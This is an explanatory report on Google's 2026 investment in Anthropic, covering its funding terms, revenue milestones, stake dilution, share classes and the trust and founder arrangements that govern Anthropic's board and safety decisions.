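# Google's investment in Anthropic: its effect on Anthropic's independence and safety governance

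## Why might Google's money matter to Anthropic's independence?

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of AI models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software. The company describes safety as its purpose. It has also needed enormous sums of money, a good part of them from Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts Google's stake at 13.4% after Anthropic first sold shares to the public that November.

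People in business have long worried that whoever funds a company may end up steering it. With Anthropic, the worry is that Google could influence whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

### The company and its mission

Anthropic was founded in 2021, mostly by a group that had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (Mollman, 2023) attributed the split to disillusionment with changes in OpenAI's strategy and culture, and quoted a former employee who felt that the leaders' talk of safety often seemed to be a cover for business concerns. Whether or not the remark is fair, it traces the fear that commercial interests will compromise safety back to Anthropic's founding, before Google had invested.

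When Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering, it gave its mission as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". That wording commits the company both to building advanced AI and to being careful about it, and these aims can conflict. Anthropic's offering page lists hopes for faster science, cures for major diseases and much higher economic growth. The dangers range from criminals misusing a model to, at the most extreme, people losing control of AI systems. A developer that takes those dangers seriously will sometimes have to hold back a model, use scarce computing power for tests, or publicise an embarrassing flaw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets rules for assessing dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding on safeguards.

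It is harder to say how much the company would give up for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the share-offering prospectus and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. If that reading is right, some of the new shareholders may not expect those sacrifices when they come.

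### Investor, supplier, reseller, competitor

Google owns shares in Anthropic and is also its supplier, reseller and competitor. Training a large AI model and running it for millions of users takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and Anthropic rents much of that capacity from cloud companies, including Google Cloud. The chips Google Cloud offers include the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google designs itself. Google also sells business customers access to Claude through Vertex AI, a Google Cloud platform, and Anthropic pays a fee on those sales. The same platform offers Gemini, Google's own model, which competes with Claude for the same customers.

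None of this is peculiar to Google. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, found all four roles at Amazon and Microsoft as well. Anthropic itself wrote in the prospectus that the three companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", a line that appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). (Customers, because they also buy Claude for their own use.)

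Google is Anthropic's shareholder, reseller, supplier and competitor, so its interest in any given safety decision can be hard to determine. Suppose Anthropic delays a new Claude model by three months to finish testing it. Google loses as a shareholder because Anthropic earns less. It also loses some reseller fees and may rent out less computing. But its Gemini team gains three months in which its strongest rival has nothing new to sell. By contrast, if Anthropic published a weakness that Gemini shared with Claude, it would hurt Google mostly as a competitor.

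### From a first investment to 14%

Google's relationship with Anthropic became public in February 2023 but began earlier. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, reports in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google, which Alphabet owns, signed the first version of a side letter with Anthropic in October 2022. A side letter is a private agreement that gives an investor rights beyond those of its shares. In *What is Anthropic?*, Confino (2023) also dates Google's first $300 million investment to the end of 2022 and notes that nobody reported it at the time.

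When the news came out, Mollman relayed figures from other newspapers that put Google's stake at roughly 10% and Anthropic's valuation at roughly $5 billion. The figures do not quite fit, since a tenth of $5 billion is $500 million, but Google may have bought in earlier at a lower price.

Google and Anthropic's relationship involved computing from the day it became public, February 3, 2023. Google Cloud (2023) announced that day that Anthropic had chosen it as "preferred cloud provider" and that Google Cloud planned to build large clusters of chips, including TPUs, for Anthropic to train and run its models on. Anthropic added that the two companies would develop AI computing systems together.

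Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. A month later Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, with $500 million upfront and the rest over time, according to Reuters' *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2023). An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg, for *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023), that Google's investment was a convertible note, which is a loan that later turns into shares. The companies' commercial ties also grew. That November, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) reported that Anthropic was using a newer generation of Google's TPU chips to run its finished models. In March 2024 the companies signed an agreement on selling Claude through Vertex AI.

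In January 2025 a person familiar with the matter confirmed to CNBC, in a report carried by NBC Miami, that Google would invest more than $1 billion on top of its earlier funding. The size of Google's stake became public in March 2025, when The New York Times obtained papers that Anthropic had submitted in an antitrust case against Google. Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic* adds that Google had invested more than $3 billion and was due to lend another $750 million in September through convertible debt. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Siegler quotes The New York Times's conclusion that the investment gave Google little control.

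Google had invested about ten times its original $300 million, but its share of Anthropic had risen only from roughly 10% to 14%, mainly because the company had become far more expensive. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion by March 2025. Each funding round also creates new shares, which reduce existing shareholders' percentage stakes. Google's stake was still about 14% just before the April 2026 deal, according to Tech Newsday's *Google to invest up to $40B in Anthropic* (2026).

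### Shares, boards and trusts

A share is part ownership of a company and usually carries a claim on part of the profits and a vote on the company's affairs. A company can separate these rights by issuing different classes of shares, including some that give holders a financial stake without a vote and some that give them votes without a financial stake. Anthropic has issued both kinds. It also has Class A shares, which the public can buy and which carry a claim on profits and one vote each. Class N shares, which go mainly to business partners such as Google and Amazon, have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. These terms are on the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from the day before the company set its share price.

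Shareholders elect a board of directors rather than running the company themselves. The board is a small group that appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest commitments. A shareholder with enough votes can therefore choose the directors and, through them, the chief executive.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the mission quoted above. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company work chiefly for the shareholders' financial benefit. An investor who cares only about returns might reasonably pay less for a PBC, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out.

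A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property for a purpose or for somebody else's benefit, as when parents put money in trust for a child. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special kind of share that has no claim on profits but lets the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of the board.

### What independence means

Companies use the word "independence" loosely. In 2024, during the British inquiry, Anthropic said that no investor or partner diminished the independence of its corporate governance or its freedom to work with others. Google said that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers and that it did not demand exclusive rights to the technology. ABC News reported both statements in *Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*. Both could be true without settling whether Google's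 money affects Anthropic's safety decisions, because a company can be well governed and use several cloud providers but still be reluctant to annoy its largest backers.

Under a narrower definition that better captures the worry, Anthropic is independent of Google to the extent that it can make safety decisions that cost Google money. Decisions that cost Google nothing, or that help Gemini, don't test this. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, valued Google's stake at roughly $135 billion in June 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. At that valuation, a safety delay that cut Anthropic's value by 1% would have cost Google about $1.35 billion on paper, before any loss of cloud business.

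The definition concerns whether Anthropic is able to hold back a profitable model, not whether it chooses to. Anthropic might be entirely free to hold one back and still release it, because its managers want the revenue or judge the risk acceptable. That would be a different kind of failing, or no failing at all, and Google's money would not explain it. Independence from Google is also not the same as independence from investors in general. Amazon's stake is slightly larger than Google's, and the public has been watching the share price too since November 2026.

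### Four routes of influence

An investor can influence a company through votes and board seats, contract terms, the company's dependence on what the investor supplies, and informal pressure, including the company's own guesses about what the investor wants. The CMA uses a similar list to decide whether one firm has "material influence" over another, the lowest degree of control that counts under British merger law.

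Votes and board seats are the standard way for an investor to influence a company. An investor with a third of the votes might help remove directors who had voted to delay a lucrative model. This kind of influence is the easiest for an outsider to check, because the rights are in the company's charter and a public company has to disclose who holds them. It is also the kind Anthropic has done most to deny Google, whose shares generally carry no vote.

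Contract terms can give an investor influence even if it has no votes. Part of Google's further funding depends on revenue targets, and Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses them (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). For example, if Anthropic held back a model for six months and missed a target as a result, Google might lawfully postpone a payment of several billion dollars. Nobody at Google would need to have an opinion about the delay, since missing the target has the same effect whether the cause was caution or a bad product. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the targets are blacked out in the public copies of the contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

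A supplier has leverage over a customer where their contract leaves the supplier some discretion. It may be able to decide which customer gets scarce chips first, how fast engineers fix a fault, and what the price will be at renewal. If Anthropic published a weakness in Gemini, for example, a displeased Google might delay a delivery of TPUs by three months and blame the factory. The CMA's guidance describes a similar financial threat, in which a lender says it will withdraw its loans unless the borrower pursues a particular policy. The strength of such a threat depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere and how badly the supplier wants the sale. Anthropic has promised Google Cloud at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, so Google also has a good deal to lose from a quarrel. Zinner points out that the contractual rights of Anthropic's suppliers do not show that any of them has put pressure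 on the company.

Google could influence Anthropic informally, without relying on a legal right or making a threat. The side letter gives Google a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues, so it has regular opportunities to make its wishes known. Google may not need to express them at all. An Anthropic manager might drop a plan to call for stricter rules on AI in search engines because a colleague remarks that Google would hate it. One relevant factor in the CMA's guidance is whether a company has become less willing to pursue certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. This form of influence is the hardest to detect because it leaves no trace in contracts or minutes, and the manager may not even think of it as influence. An investigator would have to look at internal messages, testimony from people who were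 there, and what Anthropic did when a safety decision conflicted with Google's interests.

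## What did Google commit in April 2026, and what does it own now?

On April 24, 2026, Anthropic announced that Google would invest $10 billion in cash immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. By December, Google had paid about $30 billion, and only the last $10 billion still depended on targets. Google owned a little over 13% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the public offering price.

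### The April terms

Google invested its first $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law. Investors had agreed on that valuation in February, not counting the money they were putting in. Google also promised to support a large expansion of Anthropic's computing capacity, and Anthropic soon reported an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for five gigawatts of capacity.

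On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so Google's April investment had more than doubled on paper in about five weeks. The April price may have been lower because Google and Anthropic had agreed on it earlier. In its first-quarter accounts, Google's parent company Alphabet (2026) listed a $10.0 billion commitment to a private investment and another $30.0 billion that depended on milestones, both as of March 31, more than three weeks before the April announcement.

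Alphabet did not name the "private company," but the amounts match exactly. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings in *Adding it Up* and concluded that the company was Anthropic.

Amazon also offered Anthropic up to $25 billion that spring, on top of the about $8 billion it had invested since 2023. Nolan reported that Amazon invested $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services in the next decade.

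### What unlocks the later money

Alphabet described the conditions on the $30 billion as "specified operational and financial milestones through 2030". It would pay in several instalments, each of which could take the form of shares or notes (loans). The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October give more detail on the financial milestones. Rijo, who went through all 33 exhibits, found that Google can tie the whole $30 billion to revenue targets. If Anthropic misses a target, Google can choose whether to postpone a payment.

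Besides the revenue targets, Anthropic blacked out the price of each block of chips and several of the prices at which loans turn into shares. American securities rules let a company leave out such details if it treats them as confidential and they are not material, meaning roughly that they would matter little to a reasonable investor. But the revenue targets could matter a good deal to someone worried about safety, because any delay would be risky if a target were slightly above the revenue Anthropic expects. A target at half the expected revenue would hardly affect its decisions.

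Amazon's later money depends on units of computing capacity instead, and Anthropic blacked out those numbers too. Anthropic could meet a capacity condition while holding back a finished model for more tests, since testing also uses computing capacity. Delaying the model's sale would make a revenue condition harder to meet.

### How $30 billion became $10 billion

By the time of the public offering, the $30 billion had fallen to $20 billion. Neither company has publicly explained how, but Alphabet's accounts support a fairly confident guess that it made two payments of $10 billion to Anthropic. In its second-quarter report, Alphabet (2026) listed $20.0 billion of milestone money on June 30, down from $30.0 billion three months earlier, and no longer listed the separate $10.0 billion commitment. Over the first half of the year, the total Alphabet had paid for its private holdings rose by about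 $19 billion, which is close to the sum of the two payments, though other investments also affect that total.

The second payment probably formed part of the May funding round. Anthropic said that the $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. That leaves $10 billion, which is exactly how much Google's milestone money fell. (Microsoft had also promised Anthropic $5 billion in late 2025, so some of the $10 billion could have been Microsoft's.)

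Amazon's figures show the same pattern. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $15.0 billion left on Amazon's offer by the end of July, down from $20 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives Amazon's total investment as $18 billion, made up of the original $8 billion, $5 billion in April and $5 billion in May. Amazon's payment in the May round evidently counted against what it had promised, so Google's probably did too.

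If this is right, Google released a third of the conditional money within about three months of committing it. Either Anthropic had already reached a milestone or Google chose not to wait for one.

The next $10 billion is much better documented. Google had an option to buy Class N shares, which generally carry no vote, at the same price as the public. Before the offering, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explained that any purchase would reduce Google's remaining commitment by the same amount. Google used the option, and was one of seven companies that together bought $26.0 billion of Class N shares in a sale that closed on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) put the purchases by Google and the chip designer Nvidia at $10 billion each. Zinner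 found in the final prospectus that Google's purchase cut its remaining commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion.

| Part of the $40 billion | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Initial investment, spring 2026 | $10 billion | Cash at a $350 billion valuation, no targets |
| Paid by June 30, 2026 | $10 billion | Originally subject to milestones; probably part of the May round |
| Paid November 20, 2026 | $10 billion | Originally subject to milestones; bought shares at $83 each |
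| Still to come | $10 billion | Subject to milestones through 2030 |

The November purchase therefore gave Anthropic no more money than Google had promised in April, but it removed the conditions. Anthropic got $10 billion without having to meet a revenue target.

### Why Google's percentage barely moved

On the published figures, Google spent $30 billion on Anthropic in 2026, yet its percentage stake fell. Press reports put the stake at about 14% before the April deal. Zinner puts it at 13.4% after the offering, or slightly less counting the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

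The reason is dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose a company has 100 shares and Google owns 14 of them. The company issues 10 new shares, and Google buys one. Google now owns 15 of 110 shares, or 13.6%. Its percentage fell because it bought only 10% of the new shares when it already owned 14% of the company. To keep its percentage, an investor has to buy the same proportion of the new shares as it holds of the old ones.

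In November, Anthropic raised roughly $117 billion, and Google supplied $10 billion of it, or about 8.5%. An investor with a 14% stake would have had to put in more than $16 billion to keep that share.

The April purchase is harder to reconcile with the published figures. Google was then the only buyer, or nearly so, and $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation should have added two to three percentage points to its stake, raising it from 14% to about 16%. Google's agreement with Anthropic caps its stake at 14.99%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google could have stayed under the cap for a while by buying notes instead of shares, but by September 30 Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding notes.

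A simpler explanation is that the 14% figure was out of date. It comes from court papers of March 2025, and journalists were still using it in the spring of 2026. In the meantime, Anthropic had raised a great deal from other investors, including about $30 billion in February 2026. Google's stake had probably fallen to about 11% or 12% by April, and its purchases then brought it back up to 13.4%. So Google's $30 billion did buy it a larger stake than it would otherwise have had, but most of the money went toward making up for dilution.

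Google's stake may be diluted again even if Anthropic raises no more money, because Amazon still holds notes that it can convert into shares. Technopolis News reported that converting them all would raise Amazon's stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. Google's would fall to about 12%. Google's last $10 billion would do little to offset this, since it buys less than 1% of the company at $83 a share.

### What the stakes are worth

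Google does not publish the value of its Anthropic shares, but Cape Fear Advisors' figures for Amazon allow an estimate. They imply that Amazon's shares and notes together come to about 3.5 billion shares. If those would make up 23.8% of the company, Anthropic has around 13 billion shares outstanding. Google's 13.4% is then nearly 1.8 billion shares, worth a little under $150 billion at the offering price of $83. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20.

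By the same estimate, Amazon's shares were worth about $160 billion at the offering price. Its unconverted notes bring the total to nearly $290 billion. Amazon valued the whole position at $238.7 billion on September 30, when there was no public share price.

Nolan's estimate that Google's stake was worth $135 billion in June now looks too high. Alphabet valued all of its private holdings of this kind at $124.3 billion at the end of that month, and Anthropic was only one of them, though evidently the largest. The problem is that the estimate multiplies 14% by a $965 billion valuation. Such a valuation normally includes shares that could be created from notes and employees' options, while Google's percentage counts only existing shares. At the May price, which was $58.90 after adjusting for a later share split, Google's holding would have been worth just under $100 billion.

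These are large sums even for Google. Alphabet reported a gain of $99 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) attributed most of it to Anthropic and the rocket company SpaceX, and calculated that investment gains provided $6.26 of Alphabet's $9.11 in earnings per share. Google now has a strong financial reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise, even though Anthropic competes with its Gemini team. That reason does not depend on the revenue targets and will remain after the last $10 billion is paid or lapses.

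### Does the money reward fast release?

The argument that the deal affects Anthropic's safety decisions rests on Google's right to postpone funding. If extra safety tests could make Anthropic miss a target, its managers have to weigh that risk when they decide on the tests. The deal would then give them a reason to be less cautious, even though it does not mention safety.

The incentive this argument describes is real, but it may be too small to change a decision, and it has become much smaller since April.

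In April, the conditional part of Google's commitment was $30 billion, about as much as Anthropic had raised in its February round, so losing it would have hurt Anthropic. Five weeks later Anthropic announced its May round, which included about $50 billion beyond what the cloud companies had already promised. The public offering then left Anthropic with about $117 billion after fees, according to Zinner. The $10 billion that Google can still postpone is less than a tenth of that.

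Zinner estimates that Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion by the end of September 2027. The proceeds of the offering would cover that and leave about $46 billion, before counting any revenue. Anthropic could therefore pay for its computing for at least a year without Google's last instalment.

If Google postponed a $10 billion payment, Anthropic would lose less than $10 billion, because it has to hand over shares or take on debt in return for the money. It would lose the chance to raise that sum from Google on the agreed terms, but it could try to raise it elsewhere. Rijo found that Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% a year on the notes that cover its chip rent. Borrowing $10 billion for a year at that rate would cost Anthropic $900 million in interest, or about one week's sales at its May revenue rate of more than $47 billion a year.

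That comparison is the best reason to think that the revenue targets add little pressure. A three-month delay to an important model could easily cost Anthropic more than a week's sales. If the managers are willing to bear that loss for safety, another $900 million probably won't change their minds, and if they aren't, Google's targets are not the reason. The targets could affect the decision only in the narrow case where Anthropic is so close to a threshold that a short delay would push it under.

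Alphabet's accounts also suggest that the deal was worth slightly more to Anthropic than what it could get on the open market. At the end of June, Alphabet valued its obligation to provide the remaining $20 billion as a liability of $457 million, about 2% of that amount. This is roughly what Alphabet would have had to pay another investor to take over the obligation. The estimate depends on Alphabet's own view of how likely the milestones were to be met, which outsiders can't check.

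Revenue targets don't always favour haste, either. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses, and Nolan notes that they like it partly for its attention to safety. A model that leaked their data would cost Anthropic sales, and since Google's milestones run through 2030, the loss could affect a later target. But revenue targets only discourage harms that customers notice and care about. If a model made it easier for a stranger to build a weapon, Anthropic's revenue might not suffer for years, if ever. Revenue targets reward speed most clearly in such cases, which include many of the dangers Anthropic was founded to prevent.

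The targets could also matter more in a slump. If investors lost interest in AI, Anthropic might find it hard to sell shares or borrow at 9%, and Google's $10 billion would become more valuable to it. But Anthropic's revenue would probably be falling at the same time, so Google would be most likely to have the right to postpone the payment just when Anthropic needed it. In those conditions, a manager deciding whether to delay a model would have good reason to think about what Google might do.

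Anthropic has a much bigger reason than Google's targets to want revenue. The November 2 version of its prospectus listed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. EconoTimes reported that only $213.8 billion of this can be cancelled or depends on agreements Anthropic has yet to make. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It will have to sell far more than it does now to pay for what it has ordered, even if Google cancels every target. Google's last $10 billion would cover about 1% of the commitments.

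## Who controls Anthropic's board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the company's seven co-founders have enough votes to elect the other three. Google elects none, so to influence the board it has to persuade the trustees or the founders. It therefore matters who they are and how independent the two groups are of each other.

### Five classes of shares

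Companies often issue more than one class of shares so that founders can sell most of their stake and keep control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had done so. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, lists five classes.

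| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share; 49.9% of the general shareholder vote in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors; no general vote | No |
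| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' Class F shares carry 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which fills three board seats and decides most other shareholder questions. The trust uses its Class T shares to fill four more seats in a separate vote, in which no other shareholder takes part.

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes rises as Anthropic issues Class A shares. If Class A shareholders have 1,000 votes between them, the Class F share has about 1,004. If Anthropic then sells another 1,000 Class A shares, the Class F share has about 2,008. Anthropic can therefore sell any amount of Class A stock without weakening the founders' control.

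Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together they own nearly 1.7 billion, slightly fewer than the roughly 1.8 billion that Google probably holds. Their financial stakes are therefore similar, but the founders have a majority of the general vote and Google has none of it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they do, they would together own less than 3% of the company and still have that majority.

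Founder control is new at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company asked shareholders to approve the special class of shares, The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The trust was created three years earlier.

### How directors get their seats

The founders' company can fill all three seats decided by the general shareholder vote, even if every other shareholder votes against its candidates. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

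The trust elects the other four directors and can remove them. But filling one of those seats requires additional approval, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the board's members as of October 7, about six weeks before the public offering closed.

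| Director | Position or background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and co-founder; chairs the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; joined in May 2025 | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official; joined in February 2026 | The trust |
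| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis; joined in April 2026 | The trust |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | The trust |

The preferred shareholders who elected Razavi were investors who bought voting shares while Anthropic was private. Google had no votes, so it did not help choose her. Since the offering, shareholders have filled her seat and the Amodeis' two by general vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reports that Reuters saw a draft prospectus in September that named the two Amodeis for these seats and left the third name open. Outside investors have lost the only seat they could fill without the founders' agreement, regardless of who holds it now.

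Zinner dates the trust's right to elect four directors to February 2026. Narasimhan's appointment on April 14 seems to have given the trust an actual majority for the first time, but Kreps, whom it had also appointed, resigned the next month. The vacancy left the board evenly split, with three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders.

Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had an extra vote to break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the three directors chosen by the trust had wanted to delay a dangerous model and the other three had wanted to release it, he would have decided. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but because it had left one seat empty, it could not count on winning a vote. loops urged the trust to fill the seat. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kreps since.

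With all four seats filled, directors chosen by the trust could outvote the others on anything the board decides by simple majority. They could replace Dario Amodei as chief executive, for example, though he would remain a director as long as the founders kept electing him.

The trustees can't order Anthropic to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders and replace a director whose judgment they no longer trust. If they thought a model too dangerous to sell, they would have to convince their four directors or find replacements who agreed with them, which might take until after the model's release.

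### How the trust works

Shareholders ordinarily elect all the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), so they might vote out a director who gives up too much profit for the public's sake. Anthropic set up the trust to address this weakness. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as an addition to the PBC form. The trust takes the power to elect most directors away from people who profit from the company.

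Anthropic created the Class T share in 2023, at the end of its Series C funding round. The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise gradually as time passed and the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. More than a year before that deadline, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors, and the prospectus provides for a majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before making an appointment.

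Google and other shareholders have no role in this process, but Anthropic's management has a small one. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that receives the notice, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. Advance notice doesn't give the committee a veto, but it does give Amodei, a founder, time to object privately before the trustees vote on someone who will help oversee her.

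The short terms could make trustees either more or less independent. A trustee who takes an unpopular position needs colleagues' support again within a year, and on a full trust of five, three votes would be enough to replace them. But the other trustees cast those votes, and they don't answer to Anthropic's managers or investors. If the trustees as a group became too close to the company, no outsider could vote them out.

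Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). In his view, the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could have helped preserve the mission or could cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both may be true, since founders who care about safety would probably pick trustees who care about it too, but might also pick people inclined to trust them.

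Anthropic says that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The ban on shares strongly affects their incentives. At the offering price, each founder's Class A shares were worth almost $20 billion, so a safety delay that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost each founder about $200 million on paper and a trustee nothing.

### The trustees, and one who left

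Four of the five trustee positions have holders:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and has been a trustee since 2023, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation.
- Richard Fontaine joined in 2025. He heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, joined in October 2026.

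The fifth position has been empty since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, went from helping choose most of the board to working for the executives it supervises.

Cuéllar gave up his place on the trust, so he doesn't hold both jobs at once, but there was a possible conflict of interest before he left. Trustees can't own Anthropic shares, but a senior job at the company may be worth a great deal of money, and its managers usually decide who gets one. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonising them. No public evidence shows that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he may have become interested in the job only late in his time there.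 But his move showed the remaining trustees that they might get an executive job too, and the ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive.

If trustees could not work for Anthropic until two years after leaving, the prospect of a job there would influence them much less. But some good candidates might decline to become trustees, and Anthropic would lose the chance to hire people who already knew it well.

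Stubbs's case is milder. Until the start of October he was the senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to several companies' models, including Claude. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that he remains on the faculty's AI committee. He therefore had a connection with Anthropic as a customer's representative before he joined its trust, though customers have their own reasons to want its products to be safe.

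None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. Their backgrounds could be a handicap if the trustees had to judge a technical dispute about whether a model was dangerous. But their formal job is only to choose directors, and experience running institutions is useful for that. They also need to notice when the directors they chose are too easily reassured, which is harder without technical knowledge or advisers who have it.

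### The founders' company

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company (LLC) whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority vote how to use the share, so any four of them can decide how its 50.1% of the vote is cast. Dario Amodei has one vote in seven, so he can't control Anthropic alone, unlike some founders who hold special shares in their companies.

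A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, by selling too many shares, or for misconduct or similar cause. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and remain a member. The rule about leaving is more important. It keeps the votes with people who work at Anthropic, so a founder who resigned in protest at a safety decision could lose their part in the vote that might reverse it.

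If the founders can't reach a majority, the LLC has to divide the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three oppose it and one is undecided. If 60% of Class A votes were in favour, 60% of the Class F votes would also count in favour, and the proposal would pass. As long as the Class F share exists, a split among the founders is the main way ordinary shareholders could decide a contested vote.

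Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as the Class F share lasts. This is true of daily decisions, because two founders hold the top executive jobs and the others work there too. It is less clear that the founders would control the company in a serious conflict with the trust, since they can't replace the trust's four directors in a general vote. Mowshowitz argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but whether they can depends on the rules for changing the charter.

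An alliance with the founders would be far more valuable to Google than one with public shareholders. Google already deals with the founders constantly as executives of Anthropic, which buys Google's chips and sells through its cloud. The founders also have a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, at least until they give most of it away. The trustees have no such stake and no need to negotiate with Google.

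### When most founders have left

The Class F share ends if the LLC goes 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders as members. Reuters reported that the September draft included the founders "or their successors" in that count, so the arrangement could outlast the founders' careers if that wording survived and they can pass on their places. Selling new shares would not end it, nor would the passage of time.

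After that, Class A shareholders would control the general vote and elect three directors. The trust would still elect four, because the Class T share has no expiry date. The trust would then be the most powerful body in Anthropic's governance, with no bloc of founders to oppose it.

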